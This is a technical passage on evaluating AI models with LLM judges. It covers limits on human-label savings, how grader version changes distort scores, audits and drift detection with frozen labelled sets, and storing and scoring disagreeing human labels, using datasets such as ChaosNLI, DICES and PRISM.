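Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge labels. This seriously restricts evaluations of the newest models, because the best available judge may be no better than the model being tested.

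For yes-or-no labels, the limit follows from a short calculation. With unlimited grader labels, the best-tuned PPI++ saves a share of human labels equal to the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. Suppose the model gets a share e of its answers wrong, where e is less than half, and the grader gets the same share of its verdicts wrong. The correlation is highest when all the grader's mistakes are false alarms. Its square is then

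(1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)),

which is always below one half. If e is 0.10, the most the grader can save is 44%. If half its mistakes are misses instead, the saving falls to 20%.

The company's medical grader exactly meets the theorem's condition, since it judges 75 of the 100 calibration answers correctly and 75 of the 100 are free of false claims. The formula limits its saving to 33%, and the saving calculated from its actual mix of errors is 14%. On coding answers, the grader is right 94% of the time and the model 80% of the time, so the limit does not apply and the grader could save about 67%.

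Experiments with the Rogan–Gladen correction suggest that it rarely saves human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. Only six pairs would need fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check the answers directly. The largest saving would be 31%, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, no pair would save any labels.

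A highly accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

These results are too favourable because they assume that the evaluator can choose the ideal numbers of right and wrong answers for calibration without paying to find them. They are also too harsh, because PPI++ can give a weak judge little weight and so should never need more labels than direct checking in large samples. Running the judge also costs money. For the six pairs that saved labels, the judge was worth using only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

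## Changing the grader's version without breaking comparisons

The corrections in the previous section use error rates that the company measured for one grader version. If the company or the grader's supplier changes the grader, those rates no longer apply. A score from March may not be comparable with one from June, even if the assistant has stayed the same.

### What can change

The most obvious change to a grader is new model weights, but the company may also edit the prompt, add a rule to the rubric, turn down the randomness setting, or fix a bug in the code that converts the model's answer into a label. Any of these can change the grader's error rates. For example, GPT-4's error rates on maths answers changed when only the prompt was changed.

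The model's provider can also change the grader. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to new weights without notice, and old models eventually become unavailable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study when the provider classed it as a legacy model. The company can compare an old version with a new one only while both still run.

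Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered a plan to measure how much a version change affects scores. Twelve models then scored 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of older and newer models gave these results:

| Change of version | Shift in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
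| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average score fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, with no change in the students' writing. The correlation with human scores hardly moved (0.51 before and 0.53 after), so checking only the correlation would not reveal the drop. A form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

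Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, though any single attempt could be off by about 13 points either way. Calibration helped individual scores much less. Across the twelve judges, subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on an essay from 191 points to 160.

Version changes can have even larger effects on yes-or-no decisions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5 rated 10% on that side. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. When the same version was run again on a sample of 24 papers,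 at most five changed sides, so run-to-run variation can't explain the drop. About 24% of all initial human reviews were on the accept side, which suggests that the older versions were too generous and the newer ones too harsh.

Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not help. On the smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then put 92% of papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12%.

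Guo also removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's critiques. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Much of the change therefore comes from what the models write about a paper, and adjusting how they turn a critique into a rating would not undo that part.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers fairly similarly. Their estimates of each paper's percentile correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If each version accepted the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers. With the raw ratings they agreed on 32, which is also about the number expected from two unrelated top-30% lists. But using percentiles did not clearly bring the verdicts closer to the human ratings. Guo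 plans to test them against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a model of what a new version can do to a set of scores:

score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is the grader's assessment of an output on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight it gives each one. The offset b makes the grader more generous or stricter overall, and g is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. Each part can change separately, and each change needs a different remedy.

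- **Shifted scale.** If only b changes, the grader becomes more lenient or strict but keeps the outputs in the same order. The evaluator can recalibrate, using outputs that both versions have scored to convert old scores to the new scale.
- **Changed order.** If w changes, some pairs of outputs swap places. Suppose the old version gave two proposals a 6, and the new version gives more weight to novelty and scores them 5 and 7. No formula can turn the old 6 into both numbers, so the evaluator has to rescore the old outputs with the new version or keep using the old one.
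- **Lost discrimination.** If g becomes almost flat, nearly every output gets the same score. Recalibration can't restore the missing information, so the evaluator should withhold the new grader.

The researchers tested three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights cannot change without notice. The models scored 48 research proposals chosen for the test, including some with known flaws, and a larger pool of ordinary ones. Shifts are in standard deviations:

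| Change of version | Selected proposals | Larger pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a shifted scale. A simple conversion based on 40 or more proposals from the pool removed about 80% of the average shift. But the shift varied from proposal to proposal, and a conversion fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of that variation.

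Gemma's average score on the pool shifted only slightly between versions, but the order of the proposals changed. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. This was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than Gemma 3 did, and its scores followed human ratings of soundness more closely than the other five models' scores did.

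Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between most proposals and gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, so the fault was in the final score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread. On code review, the model used a normal range of scores. An evaluator therefore can't call a model version sound or broken without specifying the prompt and the task.

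The 59% figure for Mistral is less reliable than the 93% figure. When nearly all proposals are tied, the top 30% depends mostly on how the evaluator breaks ties, and choosing at random would replace about 70% of the list. Another analysis in the same paper implies a figure of about 34%. Running the same version twice changed 38% of the list for the old version and 3% for the new one.

The researchers also tested whether the newer versions scored differently because their training had given them more information about the subject. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

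### An audit before switching

Based on these results, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the grader, made before the new version scores anything important. It uses outputs from the evaluator's own field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new version lost discrimination? If more than half its scores are identical, or the average scores of good and flawed outputs differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold it.
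2. Has the order changed by more than run-to-run noise? Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 meaning identical. If tau between the versions is lower than tau between two runs of either version, rescore the old outputs or keep the old grader.
3. Has the scale shifted? If the versions put more than 10% of outputs on different sides of the pass mark, recalibrate.

The researchers set these thresholds by convention and wrote them down after seeing much of their data. They then tried the thresholds on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash. The audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. On 220 more proposals, recalibrating reduced the GPT pair's disagreement about which ones pass from 33% to 19%.

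These trials skipped the second question. Asking it would have led to a different answer for the GPT pair. Tau between the two versions was 0.85 on the audit proposals, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version, so the rule requires rescoring. It also requires rescoring for Qwen, whose change the paper describes as mainly a shift in scale. Applied literally, the rule would almost never permit recalibration, because nearly any new version reorders a few outputs. The company should instead decide in advance how much reordering it can accept.

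About 24 outputs were enough to reach the right diagnosis for graders that worked normally. The researchers recommend checking a larger sample when a result falls close to a threshold.

### Comparing two versions on a frozen set

The company can prepare for version changes by pinning its grader version, including a dated release of the model. It should also keep a frozen comparison set, a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs that nobody uses to improve the grader's prompt. Before switching, it grades the whole set with both versions and compares their labels with each other and with the human labels. Running each version twice shows how many labels change by chance.

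Suppose the set has 200 outputs, and the two versions give these labels:

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Old version passes | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The flagged rate falls from 22% to 17%, although the outputs are the same. If each of the 18 changed labels had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time (exact two-sided test). The new version therefore probably tends to flag fewer outputs than the old one.

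Grading the same outputs with both versions makes the comparison much more precise. The 95% margin of error on the five-point fall is about 4 points, and it would be nearly 8 if each version had graded a different 200 outputs. Even so, 200 outputs would detect a true shift of this size only about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 300. Numerical scores carry more information, and Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

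The flagged rates don't show which version is better. That depends on what the human labels say about the 18 outputs on which the versions disagree. Two possible results are:

| | False claims among the 14 flagged only by the old version | False claims among the 4 flagged only by the new version | Version that is right more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 2 | 2 | New, on 14 of 18 |
| Second result | 12 | 2 | Old, on 14 of 18 |

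In the first result, the new version catches as many false claims as the old one and raises 10 fewer false alarms, so the company should adopt it. In the second, it raises just as many false alarms and misses 10 more false claims. The company should then keep the old version or revise the new one's prompt.

The company has to replace its old error rates even when the new version is clearly better. Suppose that, in the first result, reviewers also found false claims in 26 of the 30 outputs that both versions flagged and in 10 of the 152 that neither flagged. The true rate is then 40 in 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is 0.70 for both versions, but specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new flagged rate gives 20% with the new error rates and 11.7% with the old ones. Without correction, changing the version produces a false fall of 5 points, and the outdated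 correction would increase it to more than 8.

Two versions of a grader can flag the same share of outputs but disagree about which ones, so an unchanged flagged rate doesn't show that they are interchangeable. If only the old version flagged 12 of the outputs and only the new version flagged another 12, the rate would stay the same even though 24 labels had changed. The company should also check each category separately, because a grader can improve on coding answers and get worse on medical advice.

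### Re-grading old outputs

If the company has kept its old outputs, it can grade them again with the new version and compare all months on the same scale. But old records may not work properly with new grading code. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, used several releases of τ²-bench's grading program to re-grade public records from the benchmark, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks.

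One release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 old runs flipped 77 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Changes in models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

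The developers handled a later change to the banking tasks better, announcing it and publishing scores from before and after. In the runs that Liu re-graded, the correction changed some failures to passes but never the reverse. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, because the old fault had lowered some models' scores more than others'.

The telecom tasks produced a much larger error. The grading program misidentified the type of run in four files and rebuilt the test environment without the user-side tools. Every replayed call to those tools then failed, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The program printed warnings about individual steps but raised no error, and reported the scores as usual.

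The company can catch this kind of failure by first re-grading a sample of old outputs with the old version. If these labels differ from the original ones by more than the normal variation between runs, the records are incomplete or the code is misreading them. Liu also recommends publishing every label that a re-grade changes and stopping the process when too many replayed steps fail to match the record.

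A change in the graded system can also affect grading, even when the grader stays the same. On another leaderboard, a general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grading program. Only 51% of its runs received a grade, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. Grading those runs closed a 13-point gap between this agent and one built for the benchmark. Reporting the share of runs that were graded would have exposed the problem.

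### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

If a provider silently updates the hosted model used as a grader, the company can't compare the two versions beforehand. If the flagged rate then suddenly rises, the assistant may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations by having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Changes to the assistant can't affect those old outputs, so if the grader's scores move away from the human scores by more than chance would explain, the grader must have changed.

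The method uses two alarms. The main alarm tracks falling scores on new outputs, and the other tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores on the frozen set. If only the main alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the system. If the frozen-set alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the grader, unless the main alarm went off more than a set number of outputs earlier. This waiting period is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new outputs and may trigger the main alarm first.

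An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for the frozen set if the company repeats it after every new score, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, a test of this kind raised false alarms in 75% of simulated periods with no change. Li instead uses a running bet that starts with a stake of 1. To test whether the grader has become stricter, each new score multiplies the stake by

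1 + λ(q₀ − g),

where g is the latest gap between grader and human, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. If the grader hasn't changed, the stake stays at 1 on average, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and a bet in each direction, there are ten bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company checks.

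Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs. To imitate a silent update, Li switched the grader after the first 300 outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The frozen set had 200 outputs, and the grader rescored one of them for every five new outputs. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. Detection was slow, typically taking about 500 outputs. With only 50 frozen outputs, rescored a quarter as often, the method detected the change in just 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

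A more lenient grader can't trigger an alarm for falling scores, so this test shows little about whether the method identifies the right cause. A second test used a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores of new outputs. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

In half of those runs the system had also become worse, and Li still counted "grader" as the correct verdict. That verdict therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the system. After such a verdict, the company should measure the grader's new error rates and have people label some recent outputs. The method can also miss a real decline. When only the system had changed, it identified the cause in 41 of 60 runs with chatbot answers, raised no alarm in 17 and wrongly identified the grader as the cause in 2.

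The frozen set's human labels can go out of date, for example when medical guidelines change, and the method would then measure the grader against an old standard. A change in the grader that affects only one category is harder to detect, because the alarm pools the whole set. If the company is most concerned about medical advice, it should run a separate alarm on frozen medical answers, with enough of them to detect a change.

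## Storing, scoring and reporting labels with their disagreement

Agreement figures, error rates and corrected scores all come from individual labels. If the company in the running example keeps only one gold label per output, it can't recalculate these numbers when it finds a careless reviewer, changes a rule or switches to a new version of the grader. It needs to keep every label, decide how to score a grader when labels conflict, and state its rule for reducing them to a single verdict.

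### One row per label

The company should keep a table with one row for each label, never one for each output. If an adjudicator settles a disagreement, the verdict becomes another row and replaces nothing. This invented example has four rows for the support reply that promises a refund "within a few days" when refunds take eight:

| Output | Category | Rubric | Grader and version | Label | Also reasonable | Confidence | Reason | Date and time taken | Discussion |
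|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-212 | Support | 3 | Reviewer 07 | False | Not false | 60% | Refunds take eight days | 4 May, 40 s | Before |
| S-212 | Support | 3 | Reviewer 12 | Not false | False | 70% | Loose wording | 4 May, 55 s | Before |
| S-212 | Support | 3 | LLM judge, version 5 | Not false | None | 95% | No false claim found | 5 May, 2 s | Before |
| S-212 | Support | 4 | Adjudicator 02 | False | None | 90% | New rule: "a few days" means five at most | 11 May, 6 min | After |

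A gold label would have kept only the word "false". The four rows also record that the two reviewers disagreed before discussion, which the company needs for its agreement figures. Both reviewers accepted both readings, so the disagreement probably came from the vague rubric rather than from carelessness.

The rows also show that the LLM judge was following version 3 of the rubric, which had no rule about "a few days". Its label, given with 95% confidence, disagrees with the gold label, but the company should run it again with version 4 before counting an error. If the company later drops reviewer 12, or decides to flag any reply that one reviewer objects to, it can apply the change to all its old labels.

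For an LLM judge, the grader version has to include the output format. Jha kept one judge's prompt, randomness setting and seed fixed, and changed only whether it answered with a structured data object or a single token. The two formats produced the same verdict on 47% of 500 comparisons. For pairwise comparisons, each row should also record which answer came first, because Jha's three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the order changed.

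If a judge can give a probability for every label, the company should store all the probabilities. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested the benefit of using them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three collections of social science texts. In one collection, they estimated how the share of opinionated sentences differs between partisan and centrist news outlets. They corrected the models' labels with a small sample of human labels, much as PPI does.

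Keeping the probabilities made the corrected estimates more accurate in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The typical error was 3% to 21% lower than with the top label alone, and with a more elaborate correction it was 0.6% to 4% lower. Without any human labels, the probabilities gave the better estimate in only five of the nine cases, so they can't replace a human sample.

### Scoring a grader against divided labels

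Suppose 6 of 10 reviewers call a reply harmful. One grader gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.99. Both are right by majority vote, but only the first reflects the reviewers' division. Three common scores separate the two graders, with q for the share of reviewers who chose each label, p for the probability that the grader gave it, and the sum taken over all the labels:

- cross-entropy = −Σ q ln p
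- Brier score = Σ (p − q)²
- Manhattan distance = Σ |p − q|

This is the version of the Brier score in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), which compares the prediction with the reviewers' shares instead of a single right answer. Lower is better on all three scores:

| Probability of "harmful" | By majority | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
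| 0.60 | Right | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Right | 1.85 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The cross-entropy for 0.99 is −(0.6 ln 0.99 + 0.4 ln 0.01) = 1.85. Nearly all of it comes from giving a 1% chance to the label that four reviewers chose. A grader that answers 0.45 is wrong when scored against the majority label, but its answer is much closer to the reviewers' split than 0.99 is.

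The lowest possible cross-entropy for this reply is 0.67, not zero, because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy (a measure of spread) of the reviewers' own labels. Datasets with more divided items therefore get higher (worse) scores even when the grader is equally good. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.90 are equally far from 0.60, but they score 0.87 and 0.98. The score is infinite if the grader gives zero probability to a label that any reviewer chose, which can easily happen when an evaluator estimates probabilities from ten runs that all agree.

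In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replace cross-entropy with distances in a contest on predicting disagreement, citing earlier evidence that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. But distances can reward overconfidence when each item has few reviewers. Suppose 85% of a population would call a reply harmful, and three people chosen at random label it. A grader that correctly predicts 0.85 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.37 from their labels, while one that predicts 1.00 will average 0.30. The overconfident grader scores better because three reviewers are often unanimous even when the population is not.

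Cross-entropy and the Brier score don't have this fault, because a grader gets the best average score by predicting the true share, however few people label each item. The Brier score is probably the better choice for small panels because its penalties are never infinite. Even a perfect grader won't score zero, but the noise from a small panel adds the same amount, on average, to every grader's score.

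Scores on a scale need a measure that penalises a close answer less than a distant one. Suppose every reviewer rates a false claim's severity as 4 out of 5, one grader answers 5 and another answers 1. The Manhattan distance from the reviewers' distribution is the same for both graders. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, because it measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines work as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

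A grader can also get a low distance by hedging. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model predicting about 0.5 for everything scores well on contested items, where the human share is near 0.5. The evaluator should therefore check whether the grader is more uncertain about the items that divide people.

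Ni and colleagues check whether a grader's uncertainty matches that of human reviewers by correlating p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5, with the same quantity for the human labels. This check isn't enough on its own either. If a grader answers 0.8 when 20% of people say yes, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both, even though the grader favours the opposite answer. The evaluator should therefore report both the correlation and a distance between the grader's probabilities and the human proportions.

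Average scores can also hide a grader's consistent preference for certain labels. In the study by Inoshita and colleagues, three of the four general-purpose models used "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. Comparing how often the grader and the reviewers use each label would reveal this.

These scores suit questions where the target is the spread of opinion. On a question of fact, a grader can score better by copying human mistakes. If a coding answer calls a function that doesn't exist, and 4 of 10 reviewers miss it, the grader that answers 0.99 is better but would get the worse score. The company should score its factual labels against the documentation or an adjudicated verdict, and use the individual labels to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

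### Deriving a verdict with a stated threshold

The company still needs a yes-or-no verdict to decide whether to send a reply, whether a new version of the assistant passes a release test, or what headline rate to report. It can get one by flagging an output when the share of reviewers who object reaches a threshold.

In this invented example, five customers judge each of 100 support replies:

| Customers who call the reply condescending | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
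|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 50 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The share of condescending replies is 50% if one objection is enough, 25% if a majority must object and 10% if all five must. The average share of customers who object is 27.4%. The report can use any of these as a single figure if it states the rule behind it. Under the majority rule, the verdict on 18 of the replies could flip if one customer changed their mind, so the report should include that number too.

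The threshold should reflect the harm from each kind of mistake. If s is the probability that a reply is harmful, blocking it does less expected damage than sending it when

s > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10. For a factual question, s must be the probability that the claim is false, which can differ greatly from the share of reviewers who flagged it. The Dawid–Skene calculation described earlier is one way to estimate that probability. For a question about opinion, the threshold is a policy choice about how many offended customers the company will accept. In both cases the company should set the threshold before looking at the results, so that it can't choose the one that makes its assistant look best.

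### ChaosNLI and the cost of many labels

Several public datasets show what individual labels can reveal and what it takes to collect them. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which contains 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three older datasets. For two of those datasets, SNLI and MNLI, ChaosNLI includes only items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed.

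The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second states that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators thought the second followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither".

Even with panels of 100 people, the majority label can change from one panel to the next. When a separate panel of 100 labelled 200 of the MNLI items, its majority matched the first panel's on only 86%. The two panels' distributions were much more alike, at 0.07 apart on a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1. All nine language models that Nie and colleagues tested were at least 0.31 from the human labels, slightly worse than giving every label equal probability. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, but *SHALA-LLM* (2026) still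 includes the dataset as a test of how well newer models handle human disagreement.

The project paid workers up to about $0.50 for ten items, so 464,500 labels would have cost at most about $23,000. A typical label took 10 to 13 seconds. Clinicians reading medical advice would need far longer and charge far more per hour, so the company could not afford 100 of them per answer. It could collect two labels for each answer in a small sample and add more reviewers where the first two disagree, but it would have to weight the results to account for the extra labels on disputed answers.

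### DICES and careless reviewers

Low agreement can't identify careless reviewers when the task is meant to capture real differences of opinion. Nie and colleagues instead used easy items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had chosen the same label. Workers had to label five of these correctly before they could start. The researchers then mixed easy items into the real work at a rate of one in ten and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of them wrong. About 40% of workers failed the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI items, and the researchers blocked 14% through the later checks.

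Easy items test attention and understanding, but a worker can pass them and still rush the hard ones. The workers also saw the expected answer whenever they missed a check, which may have taught some of them to guess what most people would say.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, looked for careless reviewers in the smaller of their two sets, the 350 conversations described earlier. (The other set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 reviewers each.) They calculated how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. They excluded 19 of the 123 reviewers from their analysis, but their count of 43,050 rows in the dataset includes those reviewers. Other researchers can therefore apply a different test, which is useful because a fast reader may still be careful.

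Each DICES row holds one reviewer's answers about one conversation, including answers to 16 detailed safety questions in the smaller set. The overall verdict follows a stated rule: any "yes" makes the conversation unsafe, and an "unsure" without a "yes" makes it unsure. Under this rule, a reviewer who mistakenly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. Because the dataset keeps the detailed answers, anyone can recalculate the verdicts with a less sensitive rule.

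The dataset also stores an expert's verdict beside the reviewers' labels. The expert disagreed with the reviewers' majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the expert considered a conversation unsafe that the majority considered safe (30% of all conversations). Storing only one of the two verdicts would have hidden this disagreement, and storing only the majority's would also have hidden a possible safety problem.

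Careful reviewers can also be inconsistent. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. They warn that disagreement in existing datasets may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences in perspective. The company needs the repeated labels described earlier to separate these causes, and its records should identify the reviewer and date of each repeat.

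### PRISM and the privacy of reviewers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to detailed information about the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The researchers preferred scores to rankings because scores can be turned into rankings later, whereas rankings don't show how strongly someone prefers one answer. But people use the scale differently, as they do with confidence percentages.

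PRISM can show how groups of people differ in what they ask and prefer. But each conversation has only one rater, so the data can't show how much people disagree about the same response. Measuring that disagreement requires several people to label the same output, even when reviewers' identities are kept.

Each PRISM rating links to a pseudonymous ID and a profile that includes age, ethnicity, religion and country of birth. Participants gave informed consent and could decline to answer questions about themselves, but a pseudonymous ID doesn't guarantee anonymity. The smaller DICES set, for example, groups 123 reviewers by two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. That makes 30 combinations averaging about four people each, and the 16 multiracial reviewers average fewer than three per combination. A colleague who knew someone had taken part might be able to identify their row.

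The company can reduce this risk by storing profiles in a separate file with restricted access, using broad age bands, and publishing group results only when a group is large enough. Before sharing the written reasons, it should also check them for personal details. If readers only need to know the overall makeup of the reviewer group, a summary is enough. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for this summary, with DICES as an example.

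### The Learning With Disagreements contests

The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests test whether systems can predict how people's labels will divide. The first, in 2021, combined six datasets and attracted few entries. The second drew predictions from thirty teams and focused on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on combined labels obviously inappropriate for such tasks.

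In 2025, 15 teams competed on four datasets. One part of the contest asked for the distribution of labels on each item, and the other for the label that each particular annotator gave. These are the distances for the three leading systems in the first part, along with two simple baselines. Lower is better, and the columns use different scales:

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Language inference |
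|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random prediction | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

Opt-ICL, which came first overall in both parts, gives a large language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels before it predicts the next one. Twinhter, a smaller trained model, had the lowest distances on the paraphrase and language inference datasets. In both, the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels, and all three leading systems used the explanations. An explanation can reveal the label it was written for, so these results would be less impressive if the systems also had explanations for the test items.

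Predicting individuals was much harder on irony, where 506 people had each labelled some of the items. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The contest tested systems only on annotators from the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new annotators' labels.

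All three leading systems predicted each person's labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution, which required training data that kept individuals' labels separate. Examples of a person's past labels helped Opt-ICL greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its model. A company that wants to predict disagreement may therefore get most of the benefit from pseudonymous IDs, but it would still need some demographic information to check whether its grader overrides one group's views.

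### Current methods for modelling disagreement

Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and sorted the methods into three families. The oldest, which includes Dawid–Skene, assumes each item has one true label. The second trains a separate predictor for each annotator on top of a shared model. The third represents each annotator as a point in a shared space, so it can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items.

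Researchers have moved from predicting a consensus label to predicting the labels of individuals, then of groups and, most recently, the whole distribution of labels, though few methods yet predict distributions. The most successful methods use partial pooling across annotators. Most of this work models differences between people, and far less of it models ambiguous items or badly designed tasks. A company that used a model of differences between people could mistake the effects of a vague rubric for differences in its reviewers' values.

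Xu and Jurgens report that when a language model is asked to imitate people with different backgrounds, as a cheaper alternative to hiring them, the results depend heavily on the prompt and the model. Background details explain only a small part of the variation in people's labels, they report, and the imitations may repeat stereotypes. They also note that most research on fairness in this area measures differences between groups without stating what a fair result would be. Even with more accurate predictions, the company would still have to decide whose objections should count when it sets its threshold.

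### What a report should state

Readers need enough information to interpret the headline score and to compare it with a later one. The running example supplies most of it:

| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether an output contains a false claim, as judged by reviewers who follow the rubric |
| Reviewers per output | One, on 100 outputs in each category |
| Agreement | Grader with reviewers: 85%, kappa 0.58. Reviewers with each other: not measured |
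| Sensitivity by category | Coding 0.90, support 0.70, medical advice 0.60 |
| Specificity by category | Coding 0.95, support 0.90, medical advice 0.80 |
| Grader version | Dated model release, prompt, rubric, settings and scoring code |
| Raw score | 21.0% of outputs flagged |
| Corrected score | 19.1%, plus or minus 3.6 points, using PPI++ by category |
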